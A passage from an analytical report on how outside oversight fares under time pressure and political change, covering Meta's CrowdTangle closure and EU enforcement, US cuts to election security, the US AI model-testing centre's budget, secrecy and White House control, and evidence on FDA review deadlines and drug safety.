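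It is difficult to establish how many projects this ended, because a price also stops people from starting projects, and those leave no record. Researchers' expectations about the loss of CrowdTangle are better documented. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 36 people from 34 organisations in May 2024, and that 32 of them thought the closure would hinder their work. Eleven had applied for Meta's Content Library, and four had gained access.

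An organisation that opposed the closure ran this small survey three months beforehand. The answers show what people feared, and some of those seven applicants may have got access later. One respondent, an academic institution, said it would probably stop working with Facebook data and study something else. If enough researchers do that, fewer people could be watching the largest platforms even if the total amount of research stays the same.

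### The European response

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. But the law doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible", so platforms have largely decided for themselves what it means, as Meta did with its follower limits.

In April 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta, partly because it was closing CrowdTangle without an "adequate replacement" as several European elections approached. Meta responded by adding a temporary CrowdTangle dashboard for each EU country, but it still planned to shut down the whole tool in August. Two days after the shutdown, the Commission formally asked Meta what it was doing about transparency, according to Fortune's *Meta pulled its disinformation tracker from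 Facebook* (2024).

The Commission obtained a modest concession, the dashboards, but the petitioners did not get the delay they wanted. The obvious difference between them is that the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has been slow to use that power. In October 2025, it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were breaking the rules on researchers' access, with burdensome procedures that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million for restricting researchers' access, misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive, the first fine for non-compliance under the Act (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X's terms had banned eligible researchers from scraping (using software to copy public pages), and the Commission found that its application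 process put unnecessary barriers in their way.

The fine also provoked a political backlash. In January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning and presented it as a secret act of censorship, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

The EU widened researchers' legal access to platform data in 2025, but many researchers complain that platforms have carried out the law badly. The EU's case against Meta is still open. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to make illegal content easier to report, which will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The findings about researchers' access remain unresolved, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*. The complaint that Meta has no effective real-time tool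 for outsiders to monitor elections is also unresolved. The Commission told the German site netzpolitik.org that Meta had not yet made solid enough commitments on this, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*.

That complaint is now more than two and a half years old. Since then, Americans have elected a president and a new Congress, and Germans have elected a new parliament. A regulator this slow cannot protect a particular election, although it may improve access for later ones. Meta lowered the follower limit a second time a few weeks after the preliminary findings of October 2025. The timing might be a coincidence, but it is consistent with legal pressure having worked.

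### What researchers had at the 2026 midterms

At the US midterms of November 2026, approved academics and nonprofit researchers could use a Content Library that covered far more accounts than in 2024. The increase in accounts contrasts with the record that Rebekah Tromble, who runs a research institute at George Washington University, described on the day Meta announced the closure. She warned that the company had a history of making big promises to researchers "and then backtracking" (Scire, 2024).

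Outsiders also had other sources. *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (Lieb, 2026) found that 57% of the political ads about data centres on the two platforms opposed them and 3% supported them. Such research needs an archive of ads, but Meta decided in May 2025 to remove expired political ads from its archive, according to the *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* kept by Pitt Cyber at the University of Pittsburgh. Open Measures (2026), a group that tracks harmful activity online, offered daily notes on developments across several platforms from October 27 to November 10, but only to people who signed up in advance.

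None of this let local officials and reporters search Facebook themselves, for free and with immediate results, as CrowdTangle had in 2020.

Researchers also had more to check. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, reported in *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) that the 2026 elections were the first in the US with AI built into every major social media platform, as chatbots, image generators and moderators. It found that platforms gave researchers "little to no access" to these systems. American researchers have no legal right to such access, so platforms decide whether to grant it. Coverage of ordinary posts had probably improved since November 2024 for the researchers whom Meta admitted, but coverage of the new AI features was close to zero.

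### Did the election have anything to do with it?

Meta closed CrowdTangle, its monitoring tool, 83 days before a presidential election, but the closure had been coming for years and would probably have happened before long in any case. CrowdTangle became a source of conflict inside Meta in 2021, according to Social Media Today, because of concerns that it gave a misleading impression of the platform. Meta then stopped accepting new users and cut its support until the tool regularly failed to work. The timing still looks suspicious, and Meta's executives had a motive, since CrowdTangle had embarrassed them in 2020.

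The exact date looks more like a product decision. Meta had released a test version of the Content Library in 2023 and gave users five months' notice of the switch. It released later improvements on November 11, 2024 and November 10, 2025, which suggests an annual schedule, though two dates are weak evidence. Meta would have released the first of these improvements a few weeks earlier if it had wanted to help people monitoring the election. But it also gave the EU countries their own dashboards in the spring, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to hinder them. Indifference to the election therefore explains the timing better than hostility.

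Tens of thousands of people had pointed out the problem to Meta, but it decided that a delay of less than five months was not worth the trouble. Outside oversight of Facebook therefore fell shortly before a critical moment, and Meta could easily have prevented this. But the episode is weak evidence that critical moments cause such falls, because Twitter cut off academics' access to its data in 2023, when the United States had no national election.

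## US election-security and AI-testing bodies in 2025 and 2026

Governments can also cut their own monitoring. In early 2025, about 20 months before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the Trump administration began dismantling federal support for election security. During 2025 and 2026, the small US centre that tests advanced AI models gained access to more developers, but stopped publishing its findings and came under closer White House control.

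### Federal election security until 2024

States and thousands of local offices run American elections, and few of these offices can track foreign hackers on their own. Russian attempts to break into state election systems in 2016 led the federal government to offer election officials help. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018, and before each federal election through 2024 the agency gave officials threat briefings, scans for software weaknesses and advice on protecting polling places.

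CISA also paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a network through which officials warned each other of attacks. If hackers probed a system in Ohio, officials in Colorado could block them before they reached systems there.

The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated covert foreign influence, such as fake accounts run by a hostile government. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence, analysed intelligence about it.

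### What the administration cut

The Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025, and the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dissolved the Foreign Malign Influence Center later that year. Axios' *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (2025) reported that CISA laid off its election staff, including the field workers who had assessed election systems, and that EI-ISAC lost its federal funding. The administration cut about 1,000 CISA employees in total, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). PBS puts the loss at about a third of the agency's workforce.

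Most of the figures below come from two sources. One is *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026), testimony from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that opposes the cuts. The other is a set of interviews with state officials in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

| | Up to 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
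| CISA's election monitoring room | In every federal election cycle from 2018 | None in November 2025, and CISA largely absent in 2026 |
| Federal threat briefings for Georgia | 30 in 2020 | None in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity assessments of local election offices | Over 700 in 2023 and 2024 | CISA gave no figure |
| Physical security assessments | Over 1,300 in 2023 and 2024 | CISA gave no figure |
| Information sharing between states | Federal funding | States pay membership fees |

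Georgia's figures compare a presidential election with a midterm, which may exaggerate the fall. The monitoring room is better evidence because CISA had run it in midterms too. In 2024, staff used it to exchange intelligence with state officials and updated reporters every few hours, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

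The November 2025 state elections fell during the federal shutdown of October 1 to November 12, which would have left CISA short of staff in any case. But the agency had already laid off its election specialists, and it was still largely absent a year later.

CISA denied abandoning election officials and told NPR that it still offered them free services on request, but it did not say how many offices it had helped (Michigan Public, 2026). Paul Lux, who until recently chaired EI-ISAC, described "radio silence" from the agency. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, acknowledged the cutbacks but said CISA had continued to review his state's websites.

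### The administration's reasons

Trump and many Republicans in Congress argued that CISA had exceeded its powers and violated free speech rights by tracking election misinformation. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, said the agency's budget had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering" under President Biden. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, told staff that the agency had to focus on cyber and physical security. A White House spokesperson said EI-ISAC's work no longer served the department's priorities, according to an opinion article in the Miami Herald. Attorney General Pam Bondi said in her order to disband the FBI task force that this would free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses of prosecutors' powers.

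The worry about free speech is reasonable, because a government agency that monitors what citizens say about an election can easily pressure platforms to remove it. But this worry doesn't explain why officials also lost briefings on foreign hackers and tests of their computer systems, which are part of the mission Bean wanted CISA to focus on.

Time pressure doesn't explain the cuts either. The administration chose to remove the staff in early 2025, more than a year and a half before the next federal general election. Rushed overseers can usually do better with more time, but an extra month would not have helped Georgia get a briefing, because nobody was preparing one.

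The cuts were a political withdrawal, and they probably came as the need for oversight was growing. Officials from both parties were worried about attackers using AI, about Russia, and about Iran, with which the United States was at war. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that US election security could adapt as fast as foreign capabilities grew. However, the cuts followed a change of president, and their timing does not suggest that an approaching election caused them.

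The federal government did slightly more as the election drew near. CISA held a call with state officials 85 days before the vote and published a security plan 40 days before it. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised the plan by mid-August, but it came out on September 24, six days after early voting began in Minnesota. The 13-page plan listed threats such as hacked voter databases and bomb threats, but no specific threats from Russia, Iran or China in 2026. Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, called it a "nice effort", but his state had already had to spend its own money on cybersecurity.

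### What states did instead

States could buy some of the services they had lost. Minnesota expected to pay private firms about $250,000 to test its systems by trying to break into them. By April 2026, at least 13 states had paid for membership of a wider information-sharing centre that also lost its federal funding. Former CISA staff helped launch the Election Security Exchange, which gives election officials advice and threat analysis.

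Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told NOTUS that states had replaced almost all the services. Intelligence briefings were the main exception, because they are "not something that we can just go to a store and buy". Only federal agencies can legally intercept a foreign government's communications, so states could not replace the briefings however much they spent.

Local officials were less optimistic than Simon. In a Brennan Center survey published in April 2026, 75% said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts, and only 6% said the state and local response had fully made up for them. The survey asked for opinions and did not measure security. Still, many county offices are small, and they may have no testers even if their state hires its own.

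The cuts also damaged trust, which staff and briefing counts don't measure. In June 2025, hackers got into an Arizona website for political candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, delayed telling CISA because his office no longer trusted the agency to cooperate in good faith. When victims stop reporting attacks, CISA has fewer warnings to pass on to other states.

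The distrust had some basis. A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the results for the White House, according to two former officials quoted in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026). The appointees told CISA not to inform the manufacturer of any flaws it found. Staff feared that the White House would use the findings to discredit an election result it disliked. They repeatedly replied that the request was impossible, partly because the administration had just laid off the people who could have done the work.

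In that instance, CISA's reduced capacity made it harder to misuse. More staff would have helped the agency protect elections, but would also have made it more useful to an administration that wanted to cast doubt on them.

### What officials detected at the 2026 midterms

Voting on November 3 was mostly routine, according to *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026). A bomb threat briefly forced voters at an Ohio polling place outdoors to vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). For comparison, the Brennan Center counted at least 227 bomb threats around the 2024 election, according to The Spokesman-Review.

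One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to the page where voters look up ballot drop boxes. According to DiMolfetta's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026), analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 p.m. Eastern time.

State officials could still detect attacks on their own websites and tell others about them. An influence operation is much harder for them to find, because it may consist of thousands of accounts that each look ordinary. The absence of reports is weaker evidence that there were no such operations, because the government had closed the two offices that specialised in finding them. In the last days before the vote, US intelligence officials were tracking familiar efforts by Russia, China and Iran, but the cuts had made it harder to pass this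 information on to election officials, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Even well-staffed teams can take a long time to find an operation. In 2016, Russians bought political ads on Facebook, and the company did not announce that it had found them until ten months after the election.

The quiet election day is also weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. States may have replaced enough of what they lost, or foreign governments may have made less effort to interfere. The decisive margins may also have helped. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, reports that experts gave them some of the credit for the absence of the federal interference that officials had feared. Faulty equipment in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats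 were interfering with the vote, and such claims could have caused much more trouble in a close election.

Many election officials had spent the year preparing for trouble from the federal government as well as from abroad. The administration threatened to prosecute officials who accepted ballots from people it had identified as likely noncitizens, and it did not explicitly rule out seizing voting machines. CISA could not help election offices prepare for these possibilities.

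### The US centre for testing AI models

The AI testing centre was young and small when Trump took office. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and set it up within the Commerce Department in February 2024. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former adviser to the institute, said one reason for a public body was that many independent researchers lacked the computing power for thorough tests. The institute focused on whether models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, hack computers or develop more dangerous AI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release, but it could not stop a release.

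In June 2025, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. In May 2026, the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The centre's access was therefore growing as models became more capable, even though dropping "safety" from its name looks like a retreat.

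The centre has very little money for this work. It receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Split evenly among five developers, that is $2 million each, and each developer may release several models a year. If the centre had only OpenAI and Anthropic to test, the same budget would have provided $5 million each. Wider access can therefore mean less testing of each company's models unless the budget grows.

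The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. The turnover may well have disrupted the work, but AP doesn't report how many tests the centre delayed or cancelled as a result.

The six-week government shutdown in autumn 2025 posed a different risk to testing. When Congress lets funding lapse, agencies must send home employees whose work is not legally exempt, but AI companies can keep developing and releasing models, and a centre that relies on voluntary agreements cannot make them wait. The shutdown resulted from a dispute over the federal budget, so any testing lost would be a poor example of politicians withdrawing from AI oversight or of testers rushing before a launch.

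### The comparison with the UK

UK AISI is older than its American counterpart and has about eight times the budget, roughly $80 million a year compared with $10 million, although the United States has far more of the leading AI companies. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the American budget would pay for at most 40 people and the British one for 320. Both institutes also need money for computing, so they must have fewer specialists than this.

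Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, when governments were starting to talk more about AI's opportunities. Knight said that year that she had not seen a change in what the institutes worked on. Neither institute is a regulator, and both depend on developers for access before release. UK AISI has a larger budget, which can pay for better tests and more people to run them, but it still got only three days with Claude Opus 4.6.

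### The unpublished testing framework

An executive order of June 2, 2026 asked AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It also required a voluntary framework for testing the models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that officials finished the framework by the August deadline. The framework was supposed to set out how developers and the government would decide whether a model was covered, and how the government would protect the companies' secrets.

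The White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. Only companies that might take part would know the details, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excluded open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a significant gap because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open one, so testing before release matters more for an open model of the same ability.

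Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government later withheld key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

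The testing centre had also become more secretive. Hsiao (2026) wrote in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Some public work continued, and in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a test can help government agencies judge a model, but it does not give the public the centre's findings on the models it has examined.

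There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model hacks computers could help criminals, and companies may share more with testers who can keep information confidential. The danger of publishing the definition of a covered model is less clear. Secrecy also makes the framework hard to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company skipped a required test or the rules never required one.

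### Closer control by the White House

In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Six months later, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

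On November 8, AP reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership. In September, Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how the government would check that they complied.

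Moving managers to the White House could compromise the centre's independence. Critics told AP that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. The arrangement is a problem even if no one has done so, because the centre no longer publishes the reports in which outsiders might notice. The move does not in itself reduce the number of testers, their time with a model or their access to it, and a centre with the president's attention may even find it easier to get answers from companies.

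CISA's election work is a much clearer case of lower capacity, because the specialists who did it lost their jobs. At the AI centre, access grew while independence and openness declined, and it is unclear from the evidence whether its testers could do more or less than before. By August, OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some people told AP that moving closer to Trump might bring the centre more funding, but its allocation was still $10 million a year when AP's report came out.

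## Review deadlines and drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration

There are too few elections and AI releases to measure how time pressure affects the people doing the checking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has made hundreds of similar decisions about whether companies may sell a new medicine, and it has worked to deadlines since 1992. Years later, researchers can look up which medicines turned out to be dangerous.

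### More reviewers and less time

Before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which treat conditions with no satisfactory treatment or greatly improve on existing treatments. For standard drugs it was 12 months, cut to 10 in 1997.

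The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The FDA was not legally required to meet its review deadlines, but it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many. The Act therefore increased the staff available for oversight but limited the time they had for reviews.

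The deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new law, the monthly chance of approval for a priority drug still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month until 1997 and in the tenth month afterwards. The peak moved with the deadline, which is hard to explain unless reviewers were working to meet it.

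### The 2008 study

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with that of drugs it approved at any other time. The near-deadline drugs did worse on all three measures, with odds ratios of 5.5 for withdrawal from the market for safety reasons, 4.4 for a new boxed warning (the most serious warning on a US drug label), and 3.3 for the manufacturer discontinuing a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet.

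An odds ratio of 4.4 means that the odds of a problem, not the risk, are 4.4 times as high. Odds are the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without one. If 10 of every 100 ordinary drugs later get a boxed warning, their odds are 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.4 gives odds of 0.49 for near-deadline drugs, which means about 33 of every 100 get a warning. Their risk is therefore about 3.3 times as high.

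If only 1 ordinary drug in 100 gets a warning, the same odds ratio implies that about 4 near-deadline drugs in 100 do. The risk is more than four times as high, but about 96 of the 100 near-deadline drugs would still have no warning. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks only when the problem is rare, and it does not measure how rare the problem is. In the 2008 study, 14% of near-deadline drugs had a withdrawal or a boxed warning, compared with 3% of the others.

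### The FDA's objections

The FDA replied that the researchers had made mistakes in their data, and published its own count of 314 drugs approved up to 2005. These are the FDA's figures:

| | 88 near-deadline drugs | 226 other drugs | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 0.395 |

Near-deadline drugs still did worse, but chance could easily explain the gaps. A p-value of 0.19 means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if deadlines made no difference. Five of the 88 near-deadline drugs were withdrawn, two or three more than expected at the other drugs' rate. Those extra withdrawals could still matter a great deal to patients, since the five included the widely used painkiller Vioxx.

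Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too. After corrections, he reported that 15% of near-deadline drugs had a withdrawal or boxed warning, compared with 5% of the others. The FDA's two lists, combined so that each drug is counted once, give 13 of 88 near-deadline drugs (15%) and 23 of 226 others (10%). The overall rates for near-deadline drugs were almost the same, so the disagreement was about the comparison group, where Carpenter's 5% amounts to about 11 drugs and the FDA's lists had 23.

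Deciding which warnings to count is part of the difficulty. Seven of the FDA's 19 boxed warnings in the comparison group were for antidepressants and antipsychotics, and the agency had issued such warnings to whole classes of drugs in the mid-2000s. Class-wide warnings are poor evidence that reviewers rushed a particular drug's review, but leaving them out would also remove some near-deadline drugs, such as the painkiller Celebrex. The FDA also counted the antibiotic Trovan twice because it came in two chemical forms. With so few drugs, choices like these can determine whether a result is statistically significant.

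### Later studies

The 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience and the drug's novelty. The odds ratio was 3.27 for boxed warnings and 6.92 for withdrawals. For discontinued dosage forms it fell to 1.54, which was not statistically significant. The paper describes the first two odds ratios as multiples of the probability, which somewhat overstates the effects. Both estimates are also imprecise. The standard error for withdrawals implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

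The paper suggests that reviewers were less thorough with the last tasks, such as wording the label and consulting outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff said they had too little time for both. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an expert committee. But among drugs reviewed under deadlines, there was only weak evidence that near-deadline drugs got fewer committee reviews.

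Approval dates were not random, so the difference in safety may have other explanations. Reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs early and take all the available time over troubling ones, which would make drugs approved near the deadline look worse even if nobody hurried. That would explain why they did worse than drugs approved early, but not why they would do worse than drugs approved after the deadline, which should be at least as troubling.

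Two studies published in 2017 reached different conclusions. Schick, Miller and colleagues analysed 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of approval and later withdrawals or boxed warnings (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017). All of them were FDA officials, according to Mezher (*FDA Officials*, 2017), and one, Clark Nardinelli, had written the agency's published reply to the 2008 study. Downing, Shah and colleagues studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017).

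Downing's team analysed 123 events because it also included biological medicines and counted the FDA's safety announcements. Schick's team had 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with boxed warnings, so it could more easily have missed a moderate effect. Downing's team found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. Fast reviews were therefore not dangerous in themselves, perhaps because reviewers finish quickly when a drug raises few doubts.

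Comparing drugs from before and after the 1992 law is less useful because staffing, safety monitoring and the drugs themselves also changed. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* reports 21.2 withdrawals or new boxed warnings per 100 drugs before the law and 26.7 after it, but could not establish the cause. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in boxed warnings.

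The evidence that deadlines made the FDA bunch its approvals is very strong. Some of the bunched approvals were probably less safe as a result, but this is much less certain.

### Approvals before holidays and inspections late in the day

Reviewers also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals since 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. In the week before Thanksgiving, they rose in the United States but not elsewhere.

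The researchers knew of no formal December target at any of these agencies, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. They think reviewers were finishing pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the EU. For approvals at the end of the month, the increase was about 24% in the United States but only 8% in the EU. The evidence is weaker for the US December figure and the EU month-end figure, which were significant only at the 10% level in the most careful comparisons.

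Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Agencies might save difficult drugs for the end of the year.** But December drugs were no more novel than others, and the pattern remained after adjusting for the disease and for priority status.
- **Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them.** Adjusting for the size of the US market did not remove the effect.
- **Companies might time risky applications so that they come due in December.** Using American application dates, the researchers identified the drugs that should have come up for decision in December. These had no more reports than other drugs. The problem appeared only among drugs that the FDA actually approved in December.

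The effect was also larger in years with a larger share of approvals in December. This fits the idea that heavier workloads lead to poorer reviews, although the study had no data on how many applications the agencies rejected.

Ordinary working hours can have a similar effect. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Inspectors reported fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them at work late. The researchers suggested limiting daily inspections or moving paperwork to the end of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*.

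But inspectors also reported more violations just after visiting a place with poor or worsening hygiene. Seeing those conditions seems to have made them stricter at the next place, even though it was unrelated. The same overseers can thus become more lenient under time pressure and more vigilant after finding a problem.

### Harm from haste and harm from delay

Patients can also die waiting for a good drug. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. These totals are longer than the deadlines partly because the FDA can send an application back and begin another round of review. The benefit of getting drugs 14 months earlier could far outweigh the harm from some hurried decisions.

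A hypothetical example separates the benefit of faster review from the harm of hurrying at the deadline. Suppose a drug would prevent 600 deaths a year, so that approving it 14 months sooner saves 700 lives. Suppose also that hurrying at the deadline raises the chance of a serious undetected flaw from 3% to 6%, and that a flawed drug kills 5,000 people before anyone withdraws it. Hurrying then causes an expected 150 deaths (3% of 5,000), so the faster system is still well worth having. But if two more months of review would remove the extra risk, the delay would lead to 100 deaths and prevent an expected 150. For a drug that prevents 1,200 deaths a year, the same delay would lead to 200 deaths, so the FDA should approve it on time.

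Estimates of the deaths caused by rushed drug reviews are uncertain. Cohen and colleagues estimate that these reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and EU. For the lower figure, they multiplied 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reports of side effects per drug, then took 20% of the total as extra reports. This gives roughly 18,500 extra reports, of which 7.6% involve a death. The calculation treats each of those deaths as caused by the drug, although doctors and patients report suspected side effects and many side effects go unreported.

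They also point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, hurrying could do more good than harm. Even so, relaxing the standard only in December would make little sense. They suggest limiting how many drugs an agency may approve in a month, or reviewing December approvals again in January before the drugs go on sale.

### Staff cuts and faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently had fewer people to meet its deadlines. Many staff left in 2025, and in November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Some of these are probably not reviewers' jobs, so the total only roughly indicates how much reviewing capacity the FDA has lost. The agency also has no permanent head, and some analysts expect that to remain true for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’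 commissioner*).

The agency also tried to work faster while it was short of staff. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, launched a pilot programme that offered much quicker reviews for drugs judged to be national priorities. According to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026), the FDA had quietly shelved the programme by November 2026. The agency also seemed to have stopped publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug. Those letters would help researchers, who have had to leave refusals out of most deadline studies because the data were incomplete.

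It is too early to know whether these changes have made drugs less safe. Among drugs that had safety events in the study by Downing and colleagues, the first typically came about four years after approval. Companies are also behind schedule on many of the studies that the FDA orders after approval (Hilzenrath 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). Congress will probably have to decide on the deadlines before this evidence is available, because the current user-fee law expires on September 30, 2027 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*).

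### What carries over to other reviews

Researchers have found that patent approvals, court decisions and government spending surge just before deadlines, as drug approvals do. A review with a fixed end date is therefore likely to have a rush of work near the end, and managers can plan for it.

The safety results are harder to generalise, because the FDA has legal authority that many overseers lack. An FDA reviewer with serious doubts can refuse approval and send the work back to the company, but an outside evaluator who gets a few days with an AI model before release usually can't. Time pressure may therefore do more damage where the product goes on sale whether or not the reviewer has finished. But an evaluator who cannot approve or refuse anything also has less reason to rush to a favourable conclusion.

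Drug researchers can also count safety problems after approval, because each drug has a name, an approval date and a public record of warnings. Hundreds of drugs have gone through the same procedure. Even so, researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether review deadlines affect drug safety. Researchers could not detect an effect of this size in a field with only a few dozen reviews and no agreed list of failures.

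The deadline studies also don't show that oversight weakens when the stakes rise. Reviewers have less time for priority drugs, which often treat the most serious conditions, but Carpenter and colleagues found no clear evidence that the link between near-deadline approval and safety problems was stronger for priority drugs than for standard ones. An approaching deadline puts more pressure on reviewers but doesn't make the drug more dangerous. The results are therefore much more relevant to critical moments with a deadline, such as a product launch, than to those without one, such as an accident.

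## How long outside evaluators get to test AI models before release

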